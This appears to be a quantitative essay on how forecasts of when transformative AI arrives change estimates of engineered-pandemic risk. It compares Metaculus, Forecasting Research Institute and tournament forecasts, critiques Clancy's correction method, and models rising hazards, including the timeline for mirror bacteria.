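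A surprise of that size is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but the evidence behind it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material can plausibly be read in several ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with shortening the forecast but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer.

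Naam raises a more fundamental objection to the fast forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. His data contain little about Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so both sets of findings could be right. His argument gives even someone who thinks a short wait is more likely a reason to keep a substantial probability on a long one when estimating pandemic risk.

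The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the pandemic model needs one that allows for a slowdown. For example, a one-in-four chance of a ten-year slowdown would add 2.5 years to the mean wait for transformative AI. At a risk of 0.3% a year, that would add about 0.7 percentage points to the total pandemic risk.

The slowest prominent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

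To meet this definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could therefore transform the world before it meets the definition, and the panel's other answers suggest as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above. Level 9 is probably a better match for the industrial revolution than level 8. The experts' answers on general intelligence imply only about a 20% chance that AI will meet the definition by 2039 (25% of 80%). The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that 2050 is somewhat late as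 a date for transformative AI.

The panel may also underestimate how fast AI capabilities are improving. Its median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

### The risk that these forecasts imply

Published forecasts usually give only a median and quartiles, so the figures below assume that each quarter of the probability falls at the midpoint of its date range. For the Metaculus forecast, this gives waits of about 0.7, 2.6 and 6.9 years from December 2026 for the first three quarters. The last quarter begins in October 2036 and has no end date, so its wait is an assumption.

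The expert panel's 80% chance of arrival before 2100 is divided into four equal parts, with waits of 6.5, 18.5, 31.5 and 56 years. The other 20% needs separate treatment. The AI Futures Project gives a range of probabilities for arrival before 2028, which is treated as a one-year wait. The remaining probability is assigned to a 6-year wait. Each calculation treats the forecast event as if it were transformative AI and holds the hazard constant.

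| Timeline | Treatment of late dates | Risk at 0.3% a year | Risk at 1.5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | 6 years if not before 2028 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 4.0% to 6.1% |
| Metaculus | Last quarter waits 20 years | 2.2% | 10% |
| Metaculus | Last quarter waits 40 years | 3.6% | 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Only arrivals before 2100 | 8.0% | 32% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Other 20% counted up to 2100 | 10% | 39% |
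| Forecasting Research Institute | Other 20% counted forever | 26% | 46% |

Using only the Metaculus median, a wait of 3.9 years, gives a total risk of 1.2% at the lower rate of 0.3% a year. Using the full distribution of arrival dates gives about two or three times as much, and the latest quarter of the distribution accounts for between 66% and 79% of that risk. The published quartiles set no upper limit on the dates in that quarter. The August 2025 version of the question put 1.4% of the probability after 2199. At the lower rate, that 1.4% alone would add almost 0.6 percentage points to the total risk, about half the risk calculated from the median date.

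This arithmetic is correct, but there is reason to doubt the result because it applies an estimate for 2028 to the 22nd century, when biology, medicine and governments will be very different. The later the dates a forecast includes, the more the total depends on a hazard rate that nobody has tried to estimate.

The remaining 20% of the panel's probability raises the same problem. Quoting the median of 2050 without its condition leaves those futures out, which gives a risk of 8.0% at a hazard of 0.3% a year. Counting them only up to 2100 raises the total to 10.3%, of which they supply 38%. If transformative AI never arrives in them and the hazard never ends, an epidemic eventually becomes certain, and they contribute the full 20 percentage points. The mean wait for transformative AI can't be used here because it is infinite.

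The 10.3% is the most useful of the three figures. It is the chance of such an epidemic before both transformative AI and 2100, so it doesn't require a hazard rate for later centuries. Besides futures without advanced AI, the 20% includes futures in which AI transforms the economy but falls short in a few occupations, or in which the panel's members can't agree. Counting all of it as continued exposure therefore probably overstates the risk somewhat.

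Someone who can't choose between forecasts can average their totals, because the total risk is an average over arrival dates. Giving equal weight to the Metaculus forecast with a 20-year tail and the panel's forecast counted up to 2100 yields 6.3%. The panel's forecast accounts for about 82% of that. Evidence for short timelines lowers the total mainly by making long waits less likely, so moving probability to 2027 from 2060 lowers it more than moving the same amount from 2032.

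### When the hazard and the arrival date are linked

Multiplying the hazard by the chance that AI has not arrived assumes that the two are independent, so that learning the arrival date would tell us nothing about how dangerous the years before it were. Suppose that the two annual rates in the running example are equally likely, and that the two waits are too. If rate and wait are unrelated, the chance of an epidemic before transformative AI is 11.9%. The chance is 7.8% if the 1.5% rate always goes with the 6-year wait, and 16.0% if it always goes with the 24-year wait. The highest answer is about twice the lowest, even though the separate forecasts for biology and for AI are the same in all three cases.

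There is some basis for treating progress in biology and progress in AI as separate. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, observes that large AI companies drive progress in AI, while fundamental advances in the life sciences still come mostly from academic research. A policy could therefore speed up biology without bringing AI forward. He worries that dangerous capabilities would then arrive sooner without any of the defences that depend on AI arriving sooner too.

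But AI also contributes to the hazard. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that the difficulty of the research has held back biological weapons more than a lack of materials has, and he expects AI to make the research easier. If AI that can do this is also a sign that transformative AI is close, high hazards tend to come with short waits, and a calculation that treats the two as independent overstates the total.

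Forecasters link faster AI progress with greater danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2050, the estimates were 1% and 5%. The 2030 estimates, which differ by a factor of about 12, are more relevant here. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, so the 2050 estimate mostly concerns the years after transformative AI. All these estimates cover every kind of AI-related catastrophe, so we can't tell from them how much the pandemic risk would change.

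A higher risk of engineered pandemics could also delay transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a frightening advance in biological misuse led governments to hold AI back, the period of high hazard would last longer. The total risk would then be higher than if the hazard and AI's arrival date were independent, unless the same governments also made misuse harder.

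Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers similar effects for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. A later date gives society more time to put biological defences in place before the most advanced capabilities arrive, but it also allows more people to gain access to dangerous tools and leaves more years in which to use them. The note gives two researchers' estimates of the chance that a catastrophe such as war or a biological attack does lasting damage to civilisation over roughly the next century, assuming AI does not take over and no small group seizes power.

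| Full automation of AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 2035 | 4% | 3% |
| 2045 | 5% | 4.5% |

Both researchers think the extra danger of a longer wait outweighs the benefit of extra preparation. Over the 18 years, one researcher's estimate rises by an average of 0.11 percentage points a year and the other's by 0.17. These estimates can't be used to check the 0.3% rate, because they include war and concern much worse events, and the researchers call them guesses. But even if AI research is automated in 2027, they put the risk at 1.5% to 3%, most of which must come after that automation.

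Assuming that the hazard is independent of when transformative AI arrives probably overstates the risk over the next few years, because the AI that would raise the hazard most would also soon end the wait for transformative AI. If the wait lasts several decades, the assumption could easily understate the risk, as dangerous skills spread and the hazard itself may grow.

For extinction-level pandemics, S(t) should come from a forecast of when AI would arrive if no such catastrophe happened first. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of no advanced AI before 2100 may already have included futures in which a catastrophe destroyed the civilisation that would have built it. Using that forecast for S(t) would then treat some of the pandemic risk as a cause of further pandemic risk. The problem is negligible at the threshold in the running example, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would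 hardly delay AI.

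## Do long-range pandemic forecasts already allow for AI?

Many of the best-known estimates of pandemic risk cover the rest of the century rather than a single year. They probably already allow for AI, because someone who expects transformative AI to end the danger should give a lower risk through 2100 than someone who doesn't. But forecasters rarely explain how much they allowed for it, which makes it easy to count AI's effect twice.

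Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of a particular kind of pandemic by 2100. Dividing that evenly over the 73 years from December 2026 gives about 0.03% a year. But suppose she also thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it, with a median wait of 10 years, and that no such pandemic can happen afterwards. Almost all of her 2% then falls within the next few decades. The competing-risks formula from the previous section gives a yearly hazard of about 0.14% before AI arrives, about five times the simple average.

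A reader who agrees with the forecaster about AI might apply her 0.03% only to the years before AI arrives. This gives 0.4%, while her own answer was 2%, even though the two agree about everything. Her 0.03% was already low because she expected AI to cut the danger short, so the reader has allowed for AI twice.

### The tournament's forecasts

The most detailed long-range forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and could revise them after debating each other.

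Clancy converts the median answers into yearly rates. The biosecurity experts' answers imply a 98.78% chance of reaching 2030 without such a pandemic and a 92% chance of reaching 2050 without one. If none has happened by 2030, the chance of avoiding one for the next 20 years is therefore 92 divided by 98.78, or 93.1%, which implies a risk of about 0.35% a year.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate, 2023–2030 | Yearly rate, 2030–2050 | Yearly rate, 2050–2100 |
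| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' rate roughly doubles after 2030, then drops to a seventh of that level after 2050. The drop would make sense if the experts thought AI would have ended the danger in many futures by then, but there are other possible explanations.

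There were only 14 of these experts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that eight were graduate students and that the organisers recruited experts partly from groups that work on existential risk. It warns against treating the experts as representative of the field. Clancy adds that most of the changes in the yearly rates are much smaller than the spread of opinion among participants, so those differences are weak evidence of a real change in the danger.

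Some of the experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with these. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both government and other attackers, yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million people by then. Accidents might account for some of the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular causes.

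### Clancy's correction

Clancy wants the pandemic rate during what he calls the current epistemic regime, the years in which past trends are still a useful guide to the future. For this calculation, the regime ends if transformative AI arrives or if humanity dies out for some reason other than an engineered pandemic.

To estimate when the forecasters expected transformative AI, he uses a tournament question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave this a 2.75% chance and AI experts 25%. He takes each group's forecast of human extinction from all causes and removes the part due to engineered pathogens, which leaves 0.9% for superforecasters and 5.1% for experts. He treats transformative AI and extinction as mutually exclusive and adds their probabilities. The chance that the regime ends by 2100 is then 3.65% for superforecasters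 and 30.1% for experts, or about 0.05% and 0.46% a year.

Finally, he assumes that no engineered pandemic can happen after the regime ends. He reasons that the published forecast therefore equals the chance of a pandemic in the current regime multiplied by the chance that the regime still exists. Dividing the experts' 10.25% by their roughly 70% chance that the regime survives to 2100 gives 14.62%. The same calculation raises their 2050 figure from 8% to 9.06%, but raises the superforecasters' 2100 figure only from 4% to 4.16%.

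Clancy is right to raise the figures, but his method raises them too much. For example, an engineered pandemic could happen in 2060 and transformative AI could arrive in 2090. His equation gives that future no chance of a pandemic because the regime has ended by 2100, but a forecaster thinking about 2100 would have counted the pandemic.

The competing-risks calculation keeps such futures. The formula needs one more factor than in the previous section, because the forecast stops at a fixed date T years away:

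P = h / (h + λ) × (1 − e^(−(h + λ)T))

Here P is the published 10.25%, T is 77 years (2023 to 2100), and λ is the constant yearly rate that gives a 30.1% chance of the regime ending in that time. Solving the equation gives a pandemic hazard h of about 0.17% a year. If the regime didn't change, that hazard would give a 12.1% chance of a pandemic over the 77 years. The published figure therefore needs to rise by about 1.9 percentage points, less than half of Clancy's 4.4.

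Even 12.1% may be slightly high, because the calculation spreads the hazard evenly over the century, while the experts put most of the risk before 2050. Repeating the calculation separately for each of their three periods gives 11.4%. The difference from Clancy is larger after 2050, when his method implies a rate of 0.13% a year and the period-by-period calculation gives 0.06%. Dividing the whole forecast by the chance of reaching 2100 without AI also inflates the risk of pandemics in the 2030s and 2040s, and the extra risk ends up in the second half of the century.

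Both methods assume that AI eliminates the danger. If the forecasters expected AI not to affect pandemics, their 10.25% would need no correction.

### Which AI forecast to use

The size of the correction depends mainly on when the forecasters expected AI, and the tournament's answers about that conflict badly. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance, and AI experts an 87% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2100. The same groups gave only a 2.75% and a 25% chance, respectively, to economic growth above 15%.

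The table compares Clancy's method with the competing-risks formula for several of these answers. All figures for 2100 are illustrative and calculated with both rates held constant.

| Pandemic forecast by 2100 | What ends the danger | Chance of that by 2100 | Clancy's method | Competing-risks formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 4% | Growth above 15%, or extinction | 3.65% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
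| Superforecasters, 4% | Bostrom affirms general intelligence | 74.8% | 16% | 7.3% |
| Experts, 10.25% | Growth above 15% (later survey), or extinction | 10.1% | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| Experts, 10.25% | Growth above 15%, or extinction | 30.1% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Experts, 10.25% | Bostrom affirms general intelligence | 87% | 79% | 23% |

The bottom row shows most clearly that Clancy's method can go wrong. The method turns a 10% forecast into a 79% one because it attributes every pandemic in the forecast to the 13% of futures in which artificial general intelligence never arrives. The error is small and easy to miss at the low probabilities of AI that he used.

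The experts' 25% chance of rapid growth comes from only five AI experts, fewer than gave the pandemic forecasts. When 23 experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, which is the basis for the third row. They also gave a 15% chance of such growth by 2070, which contradicts 5% by 2100, since any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The people who forecast AI were also not the people who forecast pandemics. Clancy acknowledges this and relies on a finding that experts in different fields had strongly correlated views on catastrophic risk.

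Clancy also thinks he may have overstated the chance that the regime ends, because a few years of growth above 15% might not amount to a transformation. On the other hand, a disaster could end the regime without killing everyone. Counting disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would raise the experts' chance from 30.1% to 41.7%, though he suspects that humanity would recover from most of them.

For pandemics, growth above 15% is probably too demanding a test, because AI might greatly improve vaccines and the detection of new diseases without making the whole economy grow that fast. Bostrom's opinion is too easy a test because, as with the Metaculus question, general intelligence could exist for years before it changed much. A third indicator lies between the two for both groups. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that a model from the research group Epoch, using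 the participants' answers as inputs, gives a 66% chance of transformative AI by 2100 for superforecasters and 74% for experts. A reasonable range for the experts' average yearly hazard is therefore 0.15% to 0.34%, compared with 0.14% if one ignores AI.

Different expectations about AI don't explain why the experts and superforecasters disagree about pandemics. The experts' published figure for 2100 is about 2.6 times the superforecasters'. Using the Bostrom question to correct both figures for AI timelines raises that ratio to about 3.2, because the experts also expected AI sooner.

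### Whose timeline matters

The correction should use what the forecasters themselves believed about AI, even if they were wrong. In his main model, Clancy assumes a 2% yearly chance that the regime ends, but he interprets the experts' forecasts using the 0.46% he attributes to them. Once the hazard is known, a reader can combine it with any AI timeline.

The tournament's participants seem to have been wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked their forecasts for four AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also finds that every group of forecasters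 it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years.

If superforecasters expected little from AI, they had little reason to lower their pandemic forecasts because of it, so those forecasts don't need a larger correction. Someone who now expects transformative AI in 6 years can apply the superforecasters' hazard to a 6-year window without counting AI twice. The more serious problem is that people who underestimated AI probably also underestimated how much it would help an attacker, so the hazard may be out of date.

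The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about risk by 2100, so we can't use its check to decide which group to believe about pandemics either.

### Did the forecasters have AI in mind?

The calculation so far assumes that participants lowered their pandemic forecasts because they expected AI. This is possible, since the tournament asked for all-things-considered estimates, which should include every development a participant thought likely. There is also some evidence that participants' long-range answers depended on when they expected AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 when they had to assume that general intelligence or transformative AI would arrive by 2070.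 However, that result concerns a risk created by AI, not pandemic risk.

The arguments participants gave about pandemics provide less support for the idea that their forecasts already allow for AI. When teams discussed engineered and accidentally released pathogens, they wrote about how technology would put dangerous work within reach of more people and whether bioweapons have any strategic value. The summary of these discussions doesn't include AI ending the danger among the main arguments, although it isn't exhaustive.

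The drop in the experts' rate after 2050 doesn't show whether they allowed for AI either. Their forecasts for natural pandemics of the same size also drop, from 0.21% a year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.07% a year afterwards. AI could reduce both kinds of risk, but so could ordinary progress in medicine. People may also raise their answers too little when a question covers a longer period, which would make the later yearly rate look lower.

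Suppose the biosecurity experts shared the AI experts' forecasts for the Bostrom question, which were 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 87% by 2100. This assumption gives AI the largest role in the drop, but the pandemic hazard in worlds without AI would still fall from about 0.51% a year between 2030 and 2050 to 0.18% after 2050. The biosecurity experts must then have expected the hazard to fall by almost two-thirds for some reason other than AI.

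A conditional question would have avoided most of this guesswork. Researchers could ask for the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 if transformative AI has not arrived by then. The answer would give the pre-AI hazard directly, and anyone could combine it with their own AI timeline.

### Ord's and Ajeya's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over 100 years. He counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord, in the caption to his table of estimates, warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

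Dividing the risk evenly over the century gives about 0.034% a year. If Ord assumed that AI would end the danger, his yearly risk before AI must have been higher. With a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, it would be about 0.06% if the median wait for AI is 50 years and about 0.12% if it is 20 years. For someone who expects AI after exactly 24 years, the three rates give a total risk before it arrives of 0.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%. The highest is more than three times the lowest, so the missing assumption about AI matters at least as much as the factor of three in Ord's warning.

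We can learn only a little about that assumption from his other estimates. In the same table he gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, so he must have thought AI capable of causing one was at least 10% likely to arrive within the century. All three rates are consistent with that minimum.

Ord's more recent *The Precipice Revisited* adds that language models are speeding up the spread of biotechnology, but it gives no new figure for pandemics and does not discuss how the old one depends on when AI arrives. Thorstad also objects that Ord never gave enough support for the original 1 in 30. Correcting for AI doesn't answer that objection, and if the original number is unreliable, any hazard derived from it is too.

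Ajeya's 1% to 3% for existential risk from biology is different because it already allows for short AI timelines. When a commenter asked what the figure covered, she guessed that it included people using AI to make worse bioweapons and releasing them deliberately or by accident. It excluded misaligned AI systems using bioweapons to take over. The figure therefore fairly closely matches existential risk from engineered pandemics as defined in the model. It needs no adjustment for anyone who shares her timeline, because reducing it for a short exposure window would account for short timelines twice.

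Someone with a different AI timeline first has to work out the annual hazard behind her estimate, but she gives no end date for the risk and no dates for superintelligence beyond calling her colleague's timelines "pretty short" and similar to her own. If the risk runs to 2100, her median wait for AI is 10 years and AI ends the danger, her range of 1% to 3% implies a hazard of 0.07% to 0.22% a year. The 0.14% from the opening example is near the middle of that range. For someone who thinks the median wait is 24 years, the same 0.14% would give a total of about 4.2% by 2100, roughly double her central figure. If part of her 1% to 3% covers the years after superintelligence, the pre-AI hazard is lower and the longer wait adds less risk.

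### Using shorter forecasts

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to use a forecast that ends before many people expected transformative AI. The biosecurity experts' forecast runs to 2030, and even adjusting it for the AI experts' 9% chance of artificial general intelligence by then would raise the yearly hazard only from 0.175% to 0.184%.

If transformative AI is 24 years away, choosing the right forecast date matters more than correcting for AI. Averaging the experts' 2100 forecast over all the years to 2100 gives a 3.3% risk from December 2026 to the end of 2050. Using their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 instead gives more than 7%, even before correcting for AI, because they thought the danger would be greatest between those dates.

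The 0.3% in the running example also needs almost no correction, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about 2028 alone. Multiplying it by a 6-year or 24-year wait for transformative AI therefore does not double-count AI.

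## What if the hazard rises over time, or rises because of AI?

Multiplying one year's hazard by the number of years until transformative AI is correct only if the hazard stays constant. If it rises, the total depends on why. If the hazard grows every year regardless of progress in AI, a long wait becomes much more dangerous. If it rises with AI's capabilities, it reaches the same level in a short wait as in a long one, but sooner. And if each new capability adds a one-time risk when it appears, the length of the wait may not matter.

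### Three forms of the hazard

In the calendar form, biotechnology gets cheaper and more people learn to use it each year, regardless of AI. Suppose the rate starts at 0.3% a year and grows continuously at 10% a year. The cumulative hazard after T years is then

H = h₀ × (e^(gT) − 1) / g

where h₀ is the starting rate and g is its growth rate. This gives 2.5% for a 6-year wait and 30% for a 24-year wait. The last 6 of the 24 years supply about half of the 30%, because by the end the rate has reached 3.3% a year.

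In the capability form, the hazard rate depends on what AI can do. Suppose it rises evenly from 0.3% a year now to 1.5% a year when transformative AI arrives. The average is 0.9% a year however long the rise takes, so the cumulative hazard is 5.4% over 6 years and 21.6% over 24.

In the one-off form, each new capability adds risk only once, when people first get hold of it. If six such capabilities arrive before transformative AI and each adds 1% to the cumulative hazard, the total is 6% whether the wait is short or long.

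| Form of the hazard | Cumulative hazard, 6 years | Cumulative hazard, 24 years | Chance of at least one event, 6 years | Chance of at least one event, 24 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant at 0.3% | 1.8% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Calendar | 2.5% | 30% | 2.4% | 26% |
| Capability | 5.4% | 21.6% | 5.3% | 19% |
| One-off | 6% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Shortening the wait from 24 years to 6 removes about 92% of the cumulative hazard in the calendar form, 75% in the capability form and none in the one-off form. Learning that transformative AI is close should therefore greatly lower our estimate of pandemic risk before it arrives if the calendar drives the hazard, but should not change the estimate if the danger lies in the capability steps themselves.

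With these numbers, the capability form gives the higher total if the wait is shorter than about 19 years, and the calendar form does if it is longer. Someone with short timelines therefore has more reason to care about how AI models can help an attacker, while someone with long timelines has more reason to care about the general spread of biotechnology.

The 10% growth rate is an assumption, and it becomes implausible over long periods. By 2100 it would imply more than four epidemics a year, each killing over 100,000 people, and governments would surely have responded long before then.

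In the capability form, the long wait is four times as dangerous as the short one even if the rate doesn't climb evenly, as long as AI spends the same share of each wait at each level of capability. If the rate stayed at 0.3% for the first three-quarters of the wait and then jumped to 1.5%, the total would be 3.6% for the short wait and 14.4% for the long one. If it jumped after the first quarter, the totals would be 7.2% and 28.8%.

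A late jump is quite plausible. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that AI currently helps people with some expertise the most, because complete beginners fail even with help and the best experts need little of it. There are far more beginners than experts, so the hazard might rise slowly while AI helps only trained biologists, then much faster once it can help beginners succeed. Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1% to 2% for 2026 and expects it to rise significantly. His estimate is well above the 0.2% to 0.3% that the evidence from laboratory trials and surveys best supports as a starting point.

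### When faster progress stops helping

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a general formula that covers both the capability form and the one-off form. In it, the hazard rate is the danger at the current level of technology multiplied by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Faster progress also means less time at each level, so if safety policy stays the same, the total risk over a given stretch of progress is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

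If the wait shrinks from 24 years to 6, the same technological progress happens four times as fast. If ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard at a given level of technology, so the total falls to a quarter, as in the capability form. If ζ is 0.5, the total halves, and if ζ is 1, it stays the same, as in the one-off form. If ζ is 1.5, the total doubles, because new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together.

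A government that gets several years between two new capabilities in pathogen research can write rules for the first before the second arrives. If both arrive in the same year, it may not manage to write rules for either. But some safety measures cover many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every relevant experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own.

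Faster AI progress also helps less if defences improve only with time while the danger grows with AI capabilities. Vaccine trials and better ventilation in buildings take years, and faster AI may do little to shorten them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an extreme example in which technology increases the danger, safety improves only with time, and speeding up technology makes an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain.

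In a milder version, applied to the running example, the hazard climbs from 0.3% to 1.5% with AI capability, while better defences cut it continuously by 5% a year. The totals become 4.5% for the 6-year wait and 10.9% for the 24-year wait, so the long wait is about 2.4 times as dangerous as the short one, instead of four times. Defences would have to cut the hazard by about 20% a year for the short wait to lose its advantage, and both totals would then be about 2.7%. Nothing in the record of pandemic preparedness suggests improvement that fast.

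The one-off form gives the same total for both waits only if both contain the same steps. McAleese points out that delaying advanced AI leaves humanity vulnerable to step risks from other technologies. If biology produces a dangerous new capability every three years regardless of progress in AI, and each carries a 1% risk, the 6-year wait contains two of them and the 24-year wait contains eight. The shorter wait then lowers the total risk from about 8% to about 2%.

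### Clancy's two-level hazard

Clancy uses a simpler shape, a low hazard that jumps once, and calls the period after the jump the time of perils. The hazard is the annual chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, in a world that transformative AI has not yet changed. His summary table, based on the biosecurity experts' forecasts, gives 0.18% a year at first and 0.58% from 2037. His text gives 0.53% after the jump, as does his formula for 2037, but his later calculations use 0.58%.

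Clancy, not the forecasters, chose the date of the jump. The experts' forecast for 2030 sets the lower level, and their forecast for 2050 sets how much risk must fall between 2030 and 2050. A later jump leaves fewer years at the upper level, so that level must be higher to produce the same total risk. It is 0.41% a year for a jump in 2030 and 1.1% for one in 2045. Clancy wanted to err on the side of overestimating the danger, so he took the highest level that did not depend too heavily on the exact date.

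If the jump comes at the start of 2037, the 6-year wait ends four years before it and has a cumulative hazard of 1.1%. The 24-year wait includes 10 years at the lower level and 14 at the upper one, for a total of 9.9% (or 9.2% with the figure in Clancy's text). Its cumulative hazard is therefore about nine times as high, although the wait is only four times as long. For anyone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive before 2037, the upper level doesn't affect the total. Even if that level were 5% a year, the total for the 6-year wait would still be 1.1%.

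Uncertainty about the arrival date matters more when the hazard jumps late than when it is constant. If the two waits are equally likely, the cumulative hazard averages 5.5%. Using the average wait of 15 years gives only 4.7%, because that wait includes 5 years at the upper level, while the two waits average 7. With a constant hazard, using the average wait would instead slightly overstate the risk.

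The superforecasters' version follows the same pattern at a much lower level. The hazard is 0.04% a year and rises to 0.08% from 2038, which gives totals of 0.24% and about 1.5%.

The extinction risk is about 0.3% over the 24-year wait and zero over the 6-year wait, because Clancy assumes that nobody can engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction until the time of perils begins. From then on, the experts' forecasts imply an extinction hazard of about 0.023% a year. Clancy describes the assumption as conservative, which is right for his purpose because it increases the benefit of slowing science to delay the dangerous period. But in an estimate of the risk before transformative AI, it errs toward understating the risk, because it sets the extinction risk of every short wait to zero.

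The most pessimistic experts' views don't fit the two-level shape. Clancy tried to represent them with forecasts of 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After his correction for AI, these imply about 0.75% a year until 2030, 0.34% until 2050 and 0.64% afterwards. He suggests this group's views are closer to a world where the time of perils has already begun. At these rates, the cumulative hazard is about 3.7% for the 6-year wait and 9.8% for the 24-year wait. The 24-year figure is almost the same as in the two-level version, but the 6-year figure is more than three times as high. Two people can therefore agree on the risk up to 2050 and still disagree about how much of it an early arrival of AI would prevent.

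Clancy also asks whether a gradual rise would change his conclusions and whether the starting date matters. He finds that the date hardly matters. With the experts' rates, starting the time of perils next year instead of in 15 years lowers his estimate of the social return on science by about 5%. But he is weighing the danger against benefits to health and income that build up over many decades. The date matters much more in a 6-year exposure window, because a jump next year would affect almost the whole window, while a jump in 15 years would come after it had ended.

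### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, the simplest kind of mirror life, are the clearest candidate for a danger that might arise late. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating them. The scientists said the capability was at least a decade away, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, gives 10 to 30 years, citing the technical report that accompanied the warning. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. It quotes the biologist Jack Szostak, one of the scientists behind the warning: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

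The geneticist George Church disagrees sharply, saying in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the time frame is "less than a year". More than a year later, mirror life still doesn't exist, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an October 2026 Russian-language report from kz24.news. That counts only a little against Church if he meant that a determined person could make it in that time, because, Ireland reports, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying.

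Technical obstacles favour the later dates. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said that developing even an ordinary synthetic ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) or an ordinary artificial cell is a significant challenge. Making mirror bacteria would require mirror-image versions of both.

If the 10 to 30 years run from December 2024, mirror bacteria become possible between late 2034 and late 2054. The 6-year wait ends before that range begins. If every date in the range is equally likely, the 24-year wait includes an average of 6.4 years in which someone could build mirror bacteria.

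Moulange told Wiblin that Church and other leading biologists worry that AI could make mirror life possible within 10 years. None of them seems to have published an estimate of how much sooner that would be than without AI. If it is five years sooner, the 24-year wait for transformative AI includes an average of 11 years of exposure instead of 6.4, and the 6-year wait includes about a fifth of a year instead of none.

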